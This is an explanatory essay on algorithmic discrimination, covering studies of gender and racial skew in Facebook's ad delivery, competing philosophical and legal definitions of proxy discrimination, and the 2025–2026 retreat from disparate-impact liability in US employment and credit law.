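Each time a space for an advert becomes available, Facebook's software holds an auction among advertisers whose chosen audience includes the user. It combines each advertiser's bid with predictions of how people will respond to the advert and how relevant it is to that user. In effect, the software tries to get advertisers the most clicks or other responses for their money, a goal that makes no reference to sex or race.

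Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, tested how this goal affects who sees an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the advert in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 or over. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women. The gap was largest among people aged 35 to 44, where the advert got 45% more views from men than from women.

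Women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it (0.167% of views, against 0.131%), which suggests that they were not less interested. They also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not depend on a country's wealth, or on women's education and employment there.

They favour price as the explanation. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more per click for women, compared with an average suggested bid of 45 cents, and the difference was larger for women aged 25 to 44. Shops compete for these women because they buy more. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advert were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers advert had the same maximum bid for both sexes, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. Tucker told Scientific American, in *Science Career Ads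 Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that the same thing could happen to adverts for housing, insurance or shoes.

Lambrecht and Tucker could not examine Facebook's software, and they call their evidence on price suggestive. They found a skew in the same direction on Google's advertising network, Twitter and Instagram, although on Instagram men were also more likely to click. Price is unlikely to explain all of the skew. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) advertised to high school students on a social media platform where it cost the same to reach girls and boys, and girls still saw the advert less often.

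Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the effect of price from the effect of Facebook's predictions. To test price, they ran the same advert with different daily budgets, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest, as would be expected if women cost more to reach.

The researchers then held the budget and audience constant and changed the advert. One for bodybuilding went mostly to men, and one for cosmetics went mostly to women. Of the advert's parts, the image had the most effect on who was shown it. To find out whether Facebook was responding to users' clicks or to the image, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Across all American users, the invisible "male" pictures still reached an audience of about 60% men, and the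 "female" ones about 45%. Since people could not tell the squares apart, Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

The same thing happened with adverts for 11 kinds of job, which ran at the same time with the same budget and were targeted at the same audience. The lumberjack adverts reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor adverts reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. All the job adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition can't explain these differences. The share of Black viewers also varied between housing adverts, from 51% to 72%.

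Ali and colleagues uploaded North Carolina voter lists containing white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then estimated each viewer's race from the viewer's region. About 10% of the views came from outside these regions and could not be classified. The researchers stress that the results apply to their own adverts, and that another employer's advert for lumberjacks might reach different people.

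Meta has since changed the system under its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the "Variance Reduction System" that Meta built. If men make up a larger share of an advert's viewers than of the people eligible to see it, it adjusts Meta's bids to reach more women or fewer men. Meta introduced the system for housing adverts in 2023 and later for jobs and credit, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

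*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts and found that it reduced the skew but raised the advertiser's cost for each person reached. The paper proposes an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

The dispute has also reached Europe. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real job adverts with neutral wording and pictures, and found that Facebook selected viewers by sex. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said that a ruling by the Netherlands' human rights institute confirmed the discrimination (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, October 2026).

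### When cost or clicks are the real aim

A hospital may reply that it cares about cost itself, and an advertising platform that it cares about clicks. Then Y and Y* are the same, so e is zero for everybody and better measurement would change nothing. Critics then have to argue that the organisation should not pursue that aim, or should not pursue it alone.

Passi and Barocas give the example of some American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can split the money among four richer students, who pay the rest of their fees and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. People who object to this result are objecting to the university's goal, which it may be measuring quite accurately.

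The reply is only partly convincing for the hospital program. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, because saving money was one purpose of the extra care. But its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and the program's developer began to change the target after seeing the results, which suggests that cost was a convenient measure of need.

Total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that wanted only to save money. Care programmes of this kind mainly prevent emergencies but increase spending on family doctors and help at home, so they do not generally reduce total spending. Such a hospital would have done better to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, doing so raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Only the further rise to 26.7% required the hospital to value patients' health for its own sake.

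With adverts, the answer depends on whose goal one considers. Facebook earns its money from advertising, so an efficient auction may be what it wants. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the software's code would not have exposed a problem, since a reader would have found only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down. But the advertiser in their study wanted to reach both sexes, so cheap clicks were a poor target. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance with separate campaigns for each sex, Facebook refused because its anti-discrimination rules prohibited job adverts aimed at one sex.

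Ali and colleagues think some skewed audiences are acceptable. Few people are harmed if cosmetics adverts go mostly to women, but a woman who never sees an advert for a well-paid job may miss the chance to apply. So the same target can be acceptable for one product and objectionable for another.

The reply is weakest for arrests. A court deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether they will commit a crime, and a crime harms its victim whether or not the police catch anyone. Predicting arrests for their own sake is useful mainly for planning how many police cells to build.

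## What makes a criterion a proxy and not simply a relevant fact?

An organisation with a defensible goal still has to decide which facts about people to consider. Nearly all such facts, including income, height, diet and taste in music, correlate at least slightly with race, sex or religion. If any correlation were enough to make a fact a proxy, engineers could use almost none of them.

The opposite standard, that a feature must match race perfectly to count as a proxy, is just as unhelpful because there may then be no proxies at all. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, discusses a 2023 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas about laws that Congress passed after the Civil War to help "freedmen", people who had been enslaved. Thomas argued that these laws were neutral about race because some Black Americans had never been slaves.

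### What the definitions are made of

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared earlier definitions and found that they combine a few basic relationships. The table illustrates four of these relationships with a hiring model. P is the possible proxy, S is the protected characteristic, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of the outcome Y.

| Element | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
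| Capacity | P reveals S | Knowing that someone attended a women's college reveals her sex |
| Use | P affects Ŷ | The model gives graduates of women's colleges lower scores |
| Impact | Ŷ differs between groups | Women get lower scores than men overall |
| Use because of capacity | P affects Ŷ because P reveals S | The model gives these graduates lower scores because they are women |

A model can have some of these elements without the others. It could mark down graduates of women's colleges and still give women as a whole the same scores as men, if another feature favoured women. Authors also differ on which elements they require. For example, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposed tests for EU law on capacity and use.

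None of the elements has a natural threshold, and capacity has no fixed value. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with S across the world, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring program worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, whether the feature is a proxy depends on which population is used to measure the correlation. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. The language people speak at home is weak evidence of whether they are immigrants unless the model also has the country they live in as an input.

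### Four test cases

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, compares the main accounts by asking what each implies for particular cases, including these four:

- **Postcodes.** A bank's model has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan. As a result, Black and Latino applicants get fewer loans.
- **A support group.** A life insurer may not use genetic information, but its model takes account of whether a customer belongs to a Facebook group for people with a particular genetic disease. (The US federal ban covers health insurers and employers, and state laws on life insurance vary.)
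- **A women's college.** A hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges, much as Amazon's software did with the two colleges it penalised.
- **The veterans' preference.** Massachusetts gave military veterans a lifetime advantage in hiring for state civil service jobs. When the Supreme Court considered the law in 1979, women could not hold most military posts, and 97.7% of veterans were men.

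### Correlation and use

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* requires capacity and use. P is a perfect proxy if P and S each determine the other, so that there are functions *f* and *g* for which

Pr(S = f(P)) = 1 and Pr(P = g(S)) = 1.

A looser version allows for degrees. A model uses P if changing P while holding every other input fixed can change Ŷ. This account is attractive because an auditor can check both conditions from the data and the model, without knowing anyone's motives or the history of the feature.

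Requiring the prediction to work in both directions has odd results. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room someone uses is a perfect proxy for sex. Their locker number is not, because you can't tell from a person's sex which of many lockers they have. Datta and colleagues told Tschantz that a model could use the locker number to work out the room, and that the room would then be the proxy. That reply doesn't help with the women's college. Nearly all its graduates are women, but they are a very small share of all women, so the two-way association is weak. The college therefore scores low on this account, even though it is arguably the clearest of the four cases.

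A definition based on capacity and use also counts too many features as proxies, because these two conditions do not show why a feature helps the model. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which is more common in some racial groups than in others. A model that used the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia would satisfy both conditions if the association with race were strong enough, but it would be strange to call the test a proxy for race when it detects the cause of the disease.

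### Why the feature predicts

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, make the reason a criterion is useful part of the definition. A neutral practice that does more harm to a protected group is proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because of that unequal effect. This can happen because someone wants to harm the group, or because the protected trait S helps predict the outcome Y in a way the other available data cannot. In Tschantz's terms, this is use because of capacity.

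Suppose a life insurer uses membership in a support group to help predict which customers will die during the term of a policy. People with a dangerous gene have a 4% chance of dying in that time, and everyone else has a 1% chance. Half of the group's members carry the gene, compared with 1% of other customers. Members therefore have an average risk of 2.5% and other customers have an average risk of 1.03%, so membership is a useful predictor. But among people who carry the gene, members and non-members have the same 4% risk, and among people who don't, both have a 1% risk. If the model already includes whether each customer carries the gene, adding membership doesn't improve its predictions of who will die during the term.

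In Prince and Schwarcz's version, the group campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Higher premiums for members would fall mainly on Black customers, but membership would probably not be a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included each customer's race. The same feature can stand in for one protected characteristic and not for another, even if it correlates with both. The same reasoning sensibly implies that a genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia is not a proxy for race, since its result is still informative when the model includes the patient's race.

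Postcodes are a harder case. Hellman reads the account as requiring that P predict Y *only* because of its link with S. She objects that postcodes would then not be proxies for race, since they also reflect wealth and income and would still predict repayment in a model that controlled for race. In the invented town from earlier, for example, the postcode's weight fell from 0.11 in the blind model to 0.03 when the model was also given each person's group, so the postcode had some predictive power of its own.

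But Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part", and 0.08 of that 0.11, nearly three-quarters, came from the link with the group, so the postcode is a proxy by their wording. Under this looser wording, though, almost any feature that correlates with S could count as a proxy if S helps to predict Y, because omitted-variable bias will affect it. Someone then has to decide how large an effect matters, which brings back the original problem with correlation.

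Comparing the two models can also mislead. Tschantz describes two identical features that each predict Y perfectly. Ridge regression, a common method that favours small weights, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when it uses both and a weight of 1 when it uses only one. Whichever feature an auditor starts with will therefore look like a proxy for the other. The auditor needs knowledge of the subject to tell which one is actually the proxy.

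*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) objects to any test that needs Y, because the result applies to only one prediction task and ignores the feature's overall relationship to group membership. A postcode might count as a proxy in a loan model but not in a model that predicts delivery times. Prince and Schwarcz could reasonably accept this, since the two models use the postcode differently. The disagreement is partly about whether "proxy" describes a feature or a particular use of it.

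### Features that S helps to cause

Kilbertus and colleagues, whose definitions Tschantz analyses, use causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. They define a proxy as a feature that comes after S in the graph and that people choose to label as a proxy. There is proxy discrimination if setting P to a different value would change the probability of some prediction:

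Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(Ŷ = y | do(P = p′)).

Here "do" means that someone intervenes to set P, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. Unlike the test Datta and colleagues use, this one lets other features change when P does. Suppose a model predicts Ŷ = P + X, and P always causes X to equal −P. Changing P while holding X fixed would change the prediction. If X can respond, the two inputs cancel out and the prediction stays at zero, so Kilbertus and colleagues would find no discrimination.

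This account explains the link between P and S instead of just measuring it. Sex affects who attends a women's college, and in the 1970s it largely determined who could become a veteran. Race affects where people live, partly through discrimination and partly through income.

Many features reveal S without being caused by it, however. Tschantz's example is an employer who wants to avoid staff with high medical costs and so prefers applicants who are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Willingness to do this work predicts low medical costs, but neither causes the other, because both result from good health. The support group can work in the same way. A woman may join because her mother has the disease. Her mother's genes then affect both her own genes and her decision to join, but her own genes need not have caused her to join. The insurer could still use her membership to estimate her genetic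 risk, although membership would not be a proxy on this definition. (Treating her mother's genes as protected too would solve the problem in this case.)

A bigger weakness is that the definition lets people choose which variables to call proxies, when it was supposed to settle that question. Race and sex affect education, health, income and much else, so the graph will usually contain far more candidates than anyone wants to restrict.

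### Past discrimination

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson defines proxies by their causal history. As Hellman explains it, a feature is a proxy for membership of a protected group if discrimination against that group started the chain of causes that explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, a similar account that also required the feature to correlate with membership of the group. Johnson drops that requirement and calls the focus on correlation a "red herring".

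The historical account most convincingly explains why postcodes seem different from other features that correlate with race. Lenders and officials helped create segregated neighbourhoods, so a bank that now rejects people for living in them adds to the effects of that discrimination. Women's colleges probably qualify as proxies too, since many were founded when leading universities refused women. So does the veterans' preference, because the armed forces' exclusion of women explains why nearly all veterans were men.

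The support group does not qualify as a proxy. Hellman points out that people with a genetic disease, and their families, would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Someone who thinks the insurer is plainly using a proxy will find this answer hard to accept.

Dropping the correlation requirement also makes Johnson's account hard to apply. Redlining might have left a district with poor housing even though its residents today have the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A lender that avoids the district because of its poor housing could be using a proxy for race on that account. Comparing approval rates by race would not reveal this, so an engineer would need to know the district's history to detect it.

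Hellman also questions how Johnson chooses between accounts. Johnson assumes that if a case feels morally dubious, the feature probably has a significant link to the protected group. But that feeling may show only that people think the law should restrict the feature, not what the feature stands for.

### Intention

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that Massachusetts's veterans' preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" that harm. The Court upheld the law. On this view, in Hellman's terms, P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P because it correlates with S.

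A later case about age shows the appeal of this approach. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), which Prince and Schwarcz discuss, a company had dismissed an employee shortly before he became entitled to a pension. Entitlement depended on years of service, which correlate with age, but the Court said age and years of service are distinct. It added that pension status could be a proxy for age if an employer targeted employees with that status because it assumed they were likely to be older. The decision and the data could be identical with or without that assumption, and only the employer's reason would differ. Many people would say the reason makes a moral difference.

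Under the intentional account, though, almost no criterion in a learned model counts as a proxy. The model has no intentions, so Hellman concludes that proxy discrimination would occur only if a person deliberately directed the program to exclude a group. All four test cases would then count as acceptable, or at least as something other than proxy discrimination.

Someone can also intend a criterion to serve as a proxy when it has no capacity to do so. An employer might reject everyone with a surname that he wrongly believes to be Jewish. That is clearly objectionable, but if his belief is enough to make the surname a proxy, then, as Tschantz remarks, bigots can create proxies just by thinking they exist.

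The same test can apply to people who want to help a disadvantaged group. In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told organisations that receive federal money that neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" or geographic targeting, are unlawful if they function as proxies and are designed or applied to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. Hellman considers a university that tries to admit more Black and Latino students by favouring applicants whose parents did not go to university. She argues that constitutional law clearly requires such an intention for a criterion to count as a proxy, but that it is unsettled whether the intention is enough.

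The table applies each account to all four cases. Some of the answers come from Hellman or the people who proposed the accounts, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| A feature is a proxy if ... | Postcode | Support group | Women's college | Veterans' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it correlates with S and the model uses it | Yes, in a segregated city | Weakly | Weakly | Partly |
| it is useful because of its link with S | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the model learned from hiring that favoured men | No, if the aim was to reward service |
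| S helps to cause it | Yes | Only if members' own genes led them to join | Yes | Yes |
| past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| someone chose it because of its link with S | No | No | No | No |

### Hellman's two questions

No two accounts agree on all four cases. Hellman thinks better examples will not settle the matter, because each account describes a real way people use the word "proxy". She suggests asking what the word is for. In the sense that matters, calling P a proxy for S means that people should judge the use of P as strictly as the use of S. Using P then requires a much stronger justification, but it is not automatically wrong, since even using race or sex is sometimes justified.

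Hellman compares proxies in discrimination with proxies in voting. If a club member, Sarah, signs a form that lets Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy whether or not they usually agree. If the rules instead let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place, that person would be her proxy under the rules but should not be, because the purpose of a vote is to let Sarah decide. What ought to count as a proxy in voting therefore depends on what voting is for, and Hellman argues that in discrimination it depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others.

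Most people accept that discrimination means treating someone worse "because of" a trait, but the philosopher Lily Hu distinguishes two meanings of "because". Hellman illustrates them with Jack, who sincerely believes that race is irrelevant to a job. He unconsciously sees Jamal, who is Black, as less qualified than Jane, who is white, and hires Jane. Jack has discriminated by race if "because" refers to the causes of his decision, but not if it refers to his own reasons.

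Anyone who thinks discrimination depends on reasons should adopt the intentional account, which implies that there are hardly any proxies in machine learning. Those who think it depends on causes can accept any of the accounts, and will rule out as proxies only features with no causal connection to S. Much of the argument about whether algorithms use proxies is therefore an older argument about unconscious bias.

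Hellman prefers causes. She believes the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them, so a proxy has to carry a similar message. Wellesley is therefore a proxy for sex, since excluding its graduates conveys much the same message as excluding women. A postcode is a less clear but plausible proxy for race, because people associate refusing loans by area with racism. For Hellman, this association counts, not the history itself. Being the first in one's family to attend university carries no such message, so the university's preference would not use a proxy for race, even though the university chose it for its effect on race.

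This position is coherent but fits learned models awkwardly. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose work Tschantz reviews, argue that the law forbids even statistically accurate discrimination partly because openly using race reinforces hostile attitudes. They point out that a hidden proxy may not have this effect until somebody discovers it. If a model gives Wellesley graduates slightly lower scores and nobody has looked at its weights, the graduates still lose interviews, but it is hard to say what message anyone has received.

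The demeaning message is also a poor explanation of why the law would protect genetic information. Prince and Schwarcz list other purposes of anti-discrimination law that fit genetic information better, such as sharing risks across society and not discouraging people from doing valuable things. Charging members of a support group more would make people pay for their bad luck and give them a reason to leave the group, whatever message it sent. Hellman's framework leaves room for this, because applying it involves asking why each trait is protected. So the best definition of a proxy may be different for genetic risk than for race.

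### Can race be separated from its proxies?

All the accounts so far treat P and S as separate, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that for race they are not. A dataset's race column usually records how people describe themselves or how an institution has classified them, and both depend on shared ideas about who belongs to which race. Those ideas historically relied on the features that people now call proxies.

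American courts and census officials have used facts such as residence and ancestry to decide what race a person was, so these facts did more than correlate with race. In the nineteenth century, courts decided people's race by looking at their hair and the shape of their noses. Late in the century, census officials were told to count people of mixed Native American and white descent as white if they lived among white people and shared their habits, and as Indian if they lived among Indians. When Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the US military, applied for citizenship under a law that admitted only white people and people of African descent, an appeals court asked the Supreme Court about his caste, his "blood" and his birthplace. The Supreme Court decided that he was not white.

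Modern courts have not found a consistent rule either. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Hawaiian election in which only descendants of people who lived on the islands in 1778 could vote. The Court called ancestry a proxy for race, even though the rule allowed a white person with one sixty-fourth of such ancestry to vote and excluded a wholly Polynesian person whose ancestors arrived later. But in *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court declined to treat locks, a hairstyle closely associated with Black people, as a racial characteristic, because people can change their hairstyle.

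The article mainly criticizes a statistical method that includes S during training to remove its influence from the other features. This could fail in the invented town, where the postcode still had a weight of 0.03 after controlling for group membership. If local employers assume that anyone from the South belongs to B and treat them accordingly, part of that apparent effect of area is also an effect of race that the race column does not capture.

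This is a good reason to distrust claims that a model is free of race, but not a reason to stop recording race, and the article does not argue for that. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' recorded race to show that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Hellman's approach makes the problem less pressing in practice. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair use might be a proxy for disability or part of what disability is, but if a proxy deserves the same scrutiny as the trait itself, the policy deserves that scrutiny either way. Hellman admits that some cases will remain, because a feature might be part of race on some theories and still not qualify as a proxy.

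### What an engineer can decide now

Tschantz concludes that no set of elements is clearly both necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of the elements are present, as they get stronger, and as the decision becomes more important. This is little help to a court that has to say yes or no, but an engineer can investigate each element separately without first settling the definition.

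Some decisions are the same on almost any account. Nobody in this debate defends choosing a feature to exclude a protected group. It is also easy to give up a feature that stops predicting Y once the model includes S, such as support-group membership. That feature was useful to the insurer only as information about S, which the insurer was not allowed to use.

Postcodes are harder because they contain both kinds of information. Prince and Schwarcz note that a protected trait may predict an outcome only because it stands in for something else the organisation could measure. If race and postcode both predict repayment because they reflect income and wealth, the lender can ask about income and wealth. It should then check whether the postcode still improves the predictions and, if so, find out why.

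*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* proposes comparing whole models and favouring the one with the weakest total proxy power. If two models are equally accurate, a lender can choose between them without deciding how much proxy power is too much. The comparison has to cover all the inputs together, because other inputs can redundantly encode the information in a missing postcode. When the model with less proxy power is also less accurate, the comparison gives no clear answer, because someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

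Engineers can also write down why they chose each feature, and for which population and task. On the intentional account, that record is evidence of their reasons. On the other accounts, it shows when a check is out of date because the company has moved into a new city or used the feature in a new model. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* criticizes developers for removing postcodes but keeping other features that correlate just as strongly with race, often without explaining why. If developers wrote down their reasons, critics could at least dispute them.

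A fixed rule such as the veterans' preference needs a different kind of defence, because it makes no predictions that could be tested for accuracy. Its supporters have to show that its aim is worth pursuing and that a milder rule would not achieve it. Massachusetts could have rewarded military service with an advantage that lasted a few years after discharge instead of for life, and women would probably have lost fewer jobs as a result.

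## Which criteria does the law forbid?

Almost everywhere, the law forbids lenders and employers to sort people by race, sex or religion, whether openly or through a neutral criterion chosen for that purpose. The dispute is about neutral criteria that nobody chose for that purpose but that exclude more of one group than another. Most of the proxies that models learn from data are of this kind. European and British law allows such a criterion only if the organisation can justify it. In the United States, whether it is legal now depends on the type of decision, the state and whether the courts accept the federal government's new reading of the law.

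The main American statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending of all kinds. Under each, a criterion that names race, sex or religion is disparate treatment, and accurate statistics are no defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the figures, but the Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the law protects individuals, and many women die earlier than the average man. The European Court of Justice later ruled similarly on insurance in *Test-Achats*.

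The exceptions are narrow. An employer may require a particular sex, religion or national origin only if the job depends on it, and may never require a particular race. Lenders may use age in a credit score that is statistically sound. A cut-off written directly into the software, such as iTutorGroup's, is therefore easy for a court to rule on once someone has discovered it.

### Proxies chosen on purpose

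Choosing a proxy in order to exclude a group also counts as disparate treatment in American courts, but few people write such a reason down. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), the Supreme Court listed circumstantial evidence that judges may consider, including a decision's history, its effect and any departure from the usual procedure. A court would notice a sequence like MetLife's, which switched to grading neighbourhoods just as insurers stopped asking about race.

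Under the Supreme Court's *Feeney* decision, knowing that a choice will harm a group is not enough to make it intentional discrimination. If a model selects postcodes by itself and the lender keeps them because they predict default, the lender has probably not discriminated intentionally, even if its staff know which group will lose most. Disparate impact is then the only federal claim available to the people it rejects, so the current dispute over that doctrine matters a great deal for algorithms.

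### The three-step test

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The North Carolina company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded far more Black than white applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also covered practices that were fair in form but discriminatory in operation.

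Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

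For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offer the rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. In the invented town, the blind lender approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, so B's rate is a ninth of A's. At the second step, the lender would point out that people in the South default more often. Most of the argument would then be about the third step, where the question is whether the lender could predict default just as well from something like income.

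The disparate-impact test can push an employer towards conduct that the rest of the statute forbids. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Justice Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law was compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

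### The federal retreat

In his April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the agencies have tried to reinterpret the statutes instead.

For employment, the main document is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers. They accept that Congress put the three-step test into the statute, but conclude that it is constitutional only as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination. They would therefore change each step. The person suing would need stronger proof that the specific practice caused the gap. The employer would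 only have to show that the practice was a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and courts would presume that practices such as aptitude tests and background checks were related to the job. Any proposed alternative would have to work as well as the employer's practice, including on cost.

The second change is the most important for algorithms. A model that predicts job performance even slightly better than chance has a rational purpose, so almost any learned proxy would pass. The opinion supports this reading with old cases in which "necessary" meant only useful or convenient. The reading is strained for a defence called business necessity, and it leaves much less of *Griggs* in force than most employers have assumed since 1991. The opinion's concern about racial quotas has better support, because the Supreme Court shared it in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), even as it allowed disparate-impact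 claims under the Fair Housing Act.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases. But the government is less likely to bring one. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. Its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased.

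Private lawsuits continue, and the most closely watched is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, and held that a software company could be liable as the employers' agent. Without the disparate-impact doctrine, Mobley would have had no federal claim left. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The case continued into 2026, and those rulings did not decide whether the software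 discriminates.

### The new credit rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules on credit discrimination. For almost 50 years, those rules recognised an "effects test". A lender could break the law through a neutral practice that harmed one group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed that test, effective 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics.

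Both parts of that definition must be met, so a postcode that reveals race perfectly is lawful under the rule if the lender had no such intention. The rule therefore adopts the intentional account of proxies from the philosophical debate.

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the credit statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for language about the consequences of an action and found it in the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The credit statute forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits, but has no comparable phrase about consequences.

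Opponents reply that a 1976 Senate report on the credit statute said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Their best textual argument is that *Inclusive Communities* also allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgages, whose wording is much like the credit statute's. The CFPB answers that this section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, whereas the credit statute has no comparable indication. That distinction is possible, but it is a weak basis for reversing half a century of practice. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute, though with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that such claims exist.

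Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that borrowers can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit statute if they persuade the court that the CFPB is wrong. For mortgages, they can use the Fair Housing Act instead, although HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the only alternative is state law.

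Opponents have sued twice. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in Washington, D.C. on 27 May, accuses the CFPB of contradicting 50 years of consistent authority. According to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI. Both companies help lenders test their models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the old rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the second suit, which the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the first case as still in progress that day, and neither court appears to have decided on the rule by early December.

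The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the credit statute, took the same position in August 2026. Under its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC will no longer bring any disparate-impact cases. It will still pursue intentional discrimination and examine whether neutral policies hide a discriminatory motive. The FTC also abandoned a theory it first used in 2022, that discrimination is an "unfair" practice under general consumer law. That theory could have applied to businesses that no discrimination statute covers. At the same time, the FTC relaxed parts of earlier orders against two car dealers and a person formerly connected with a third.

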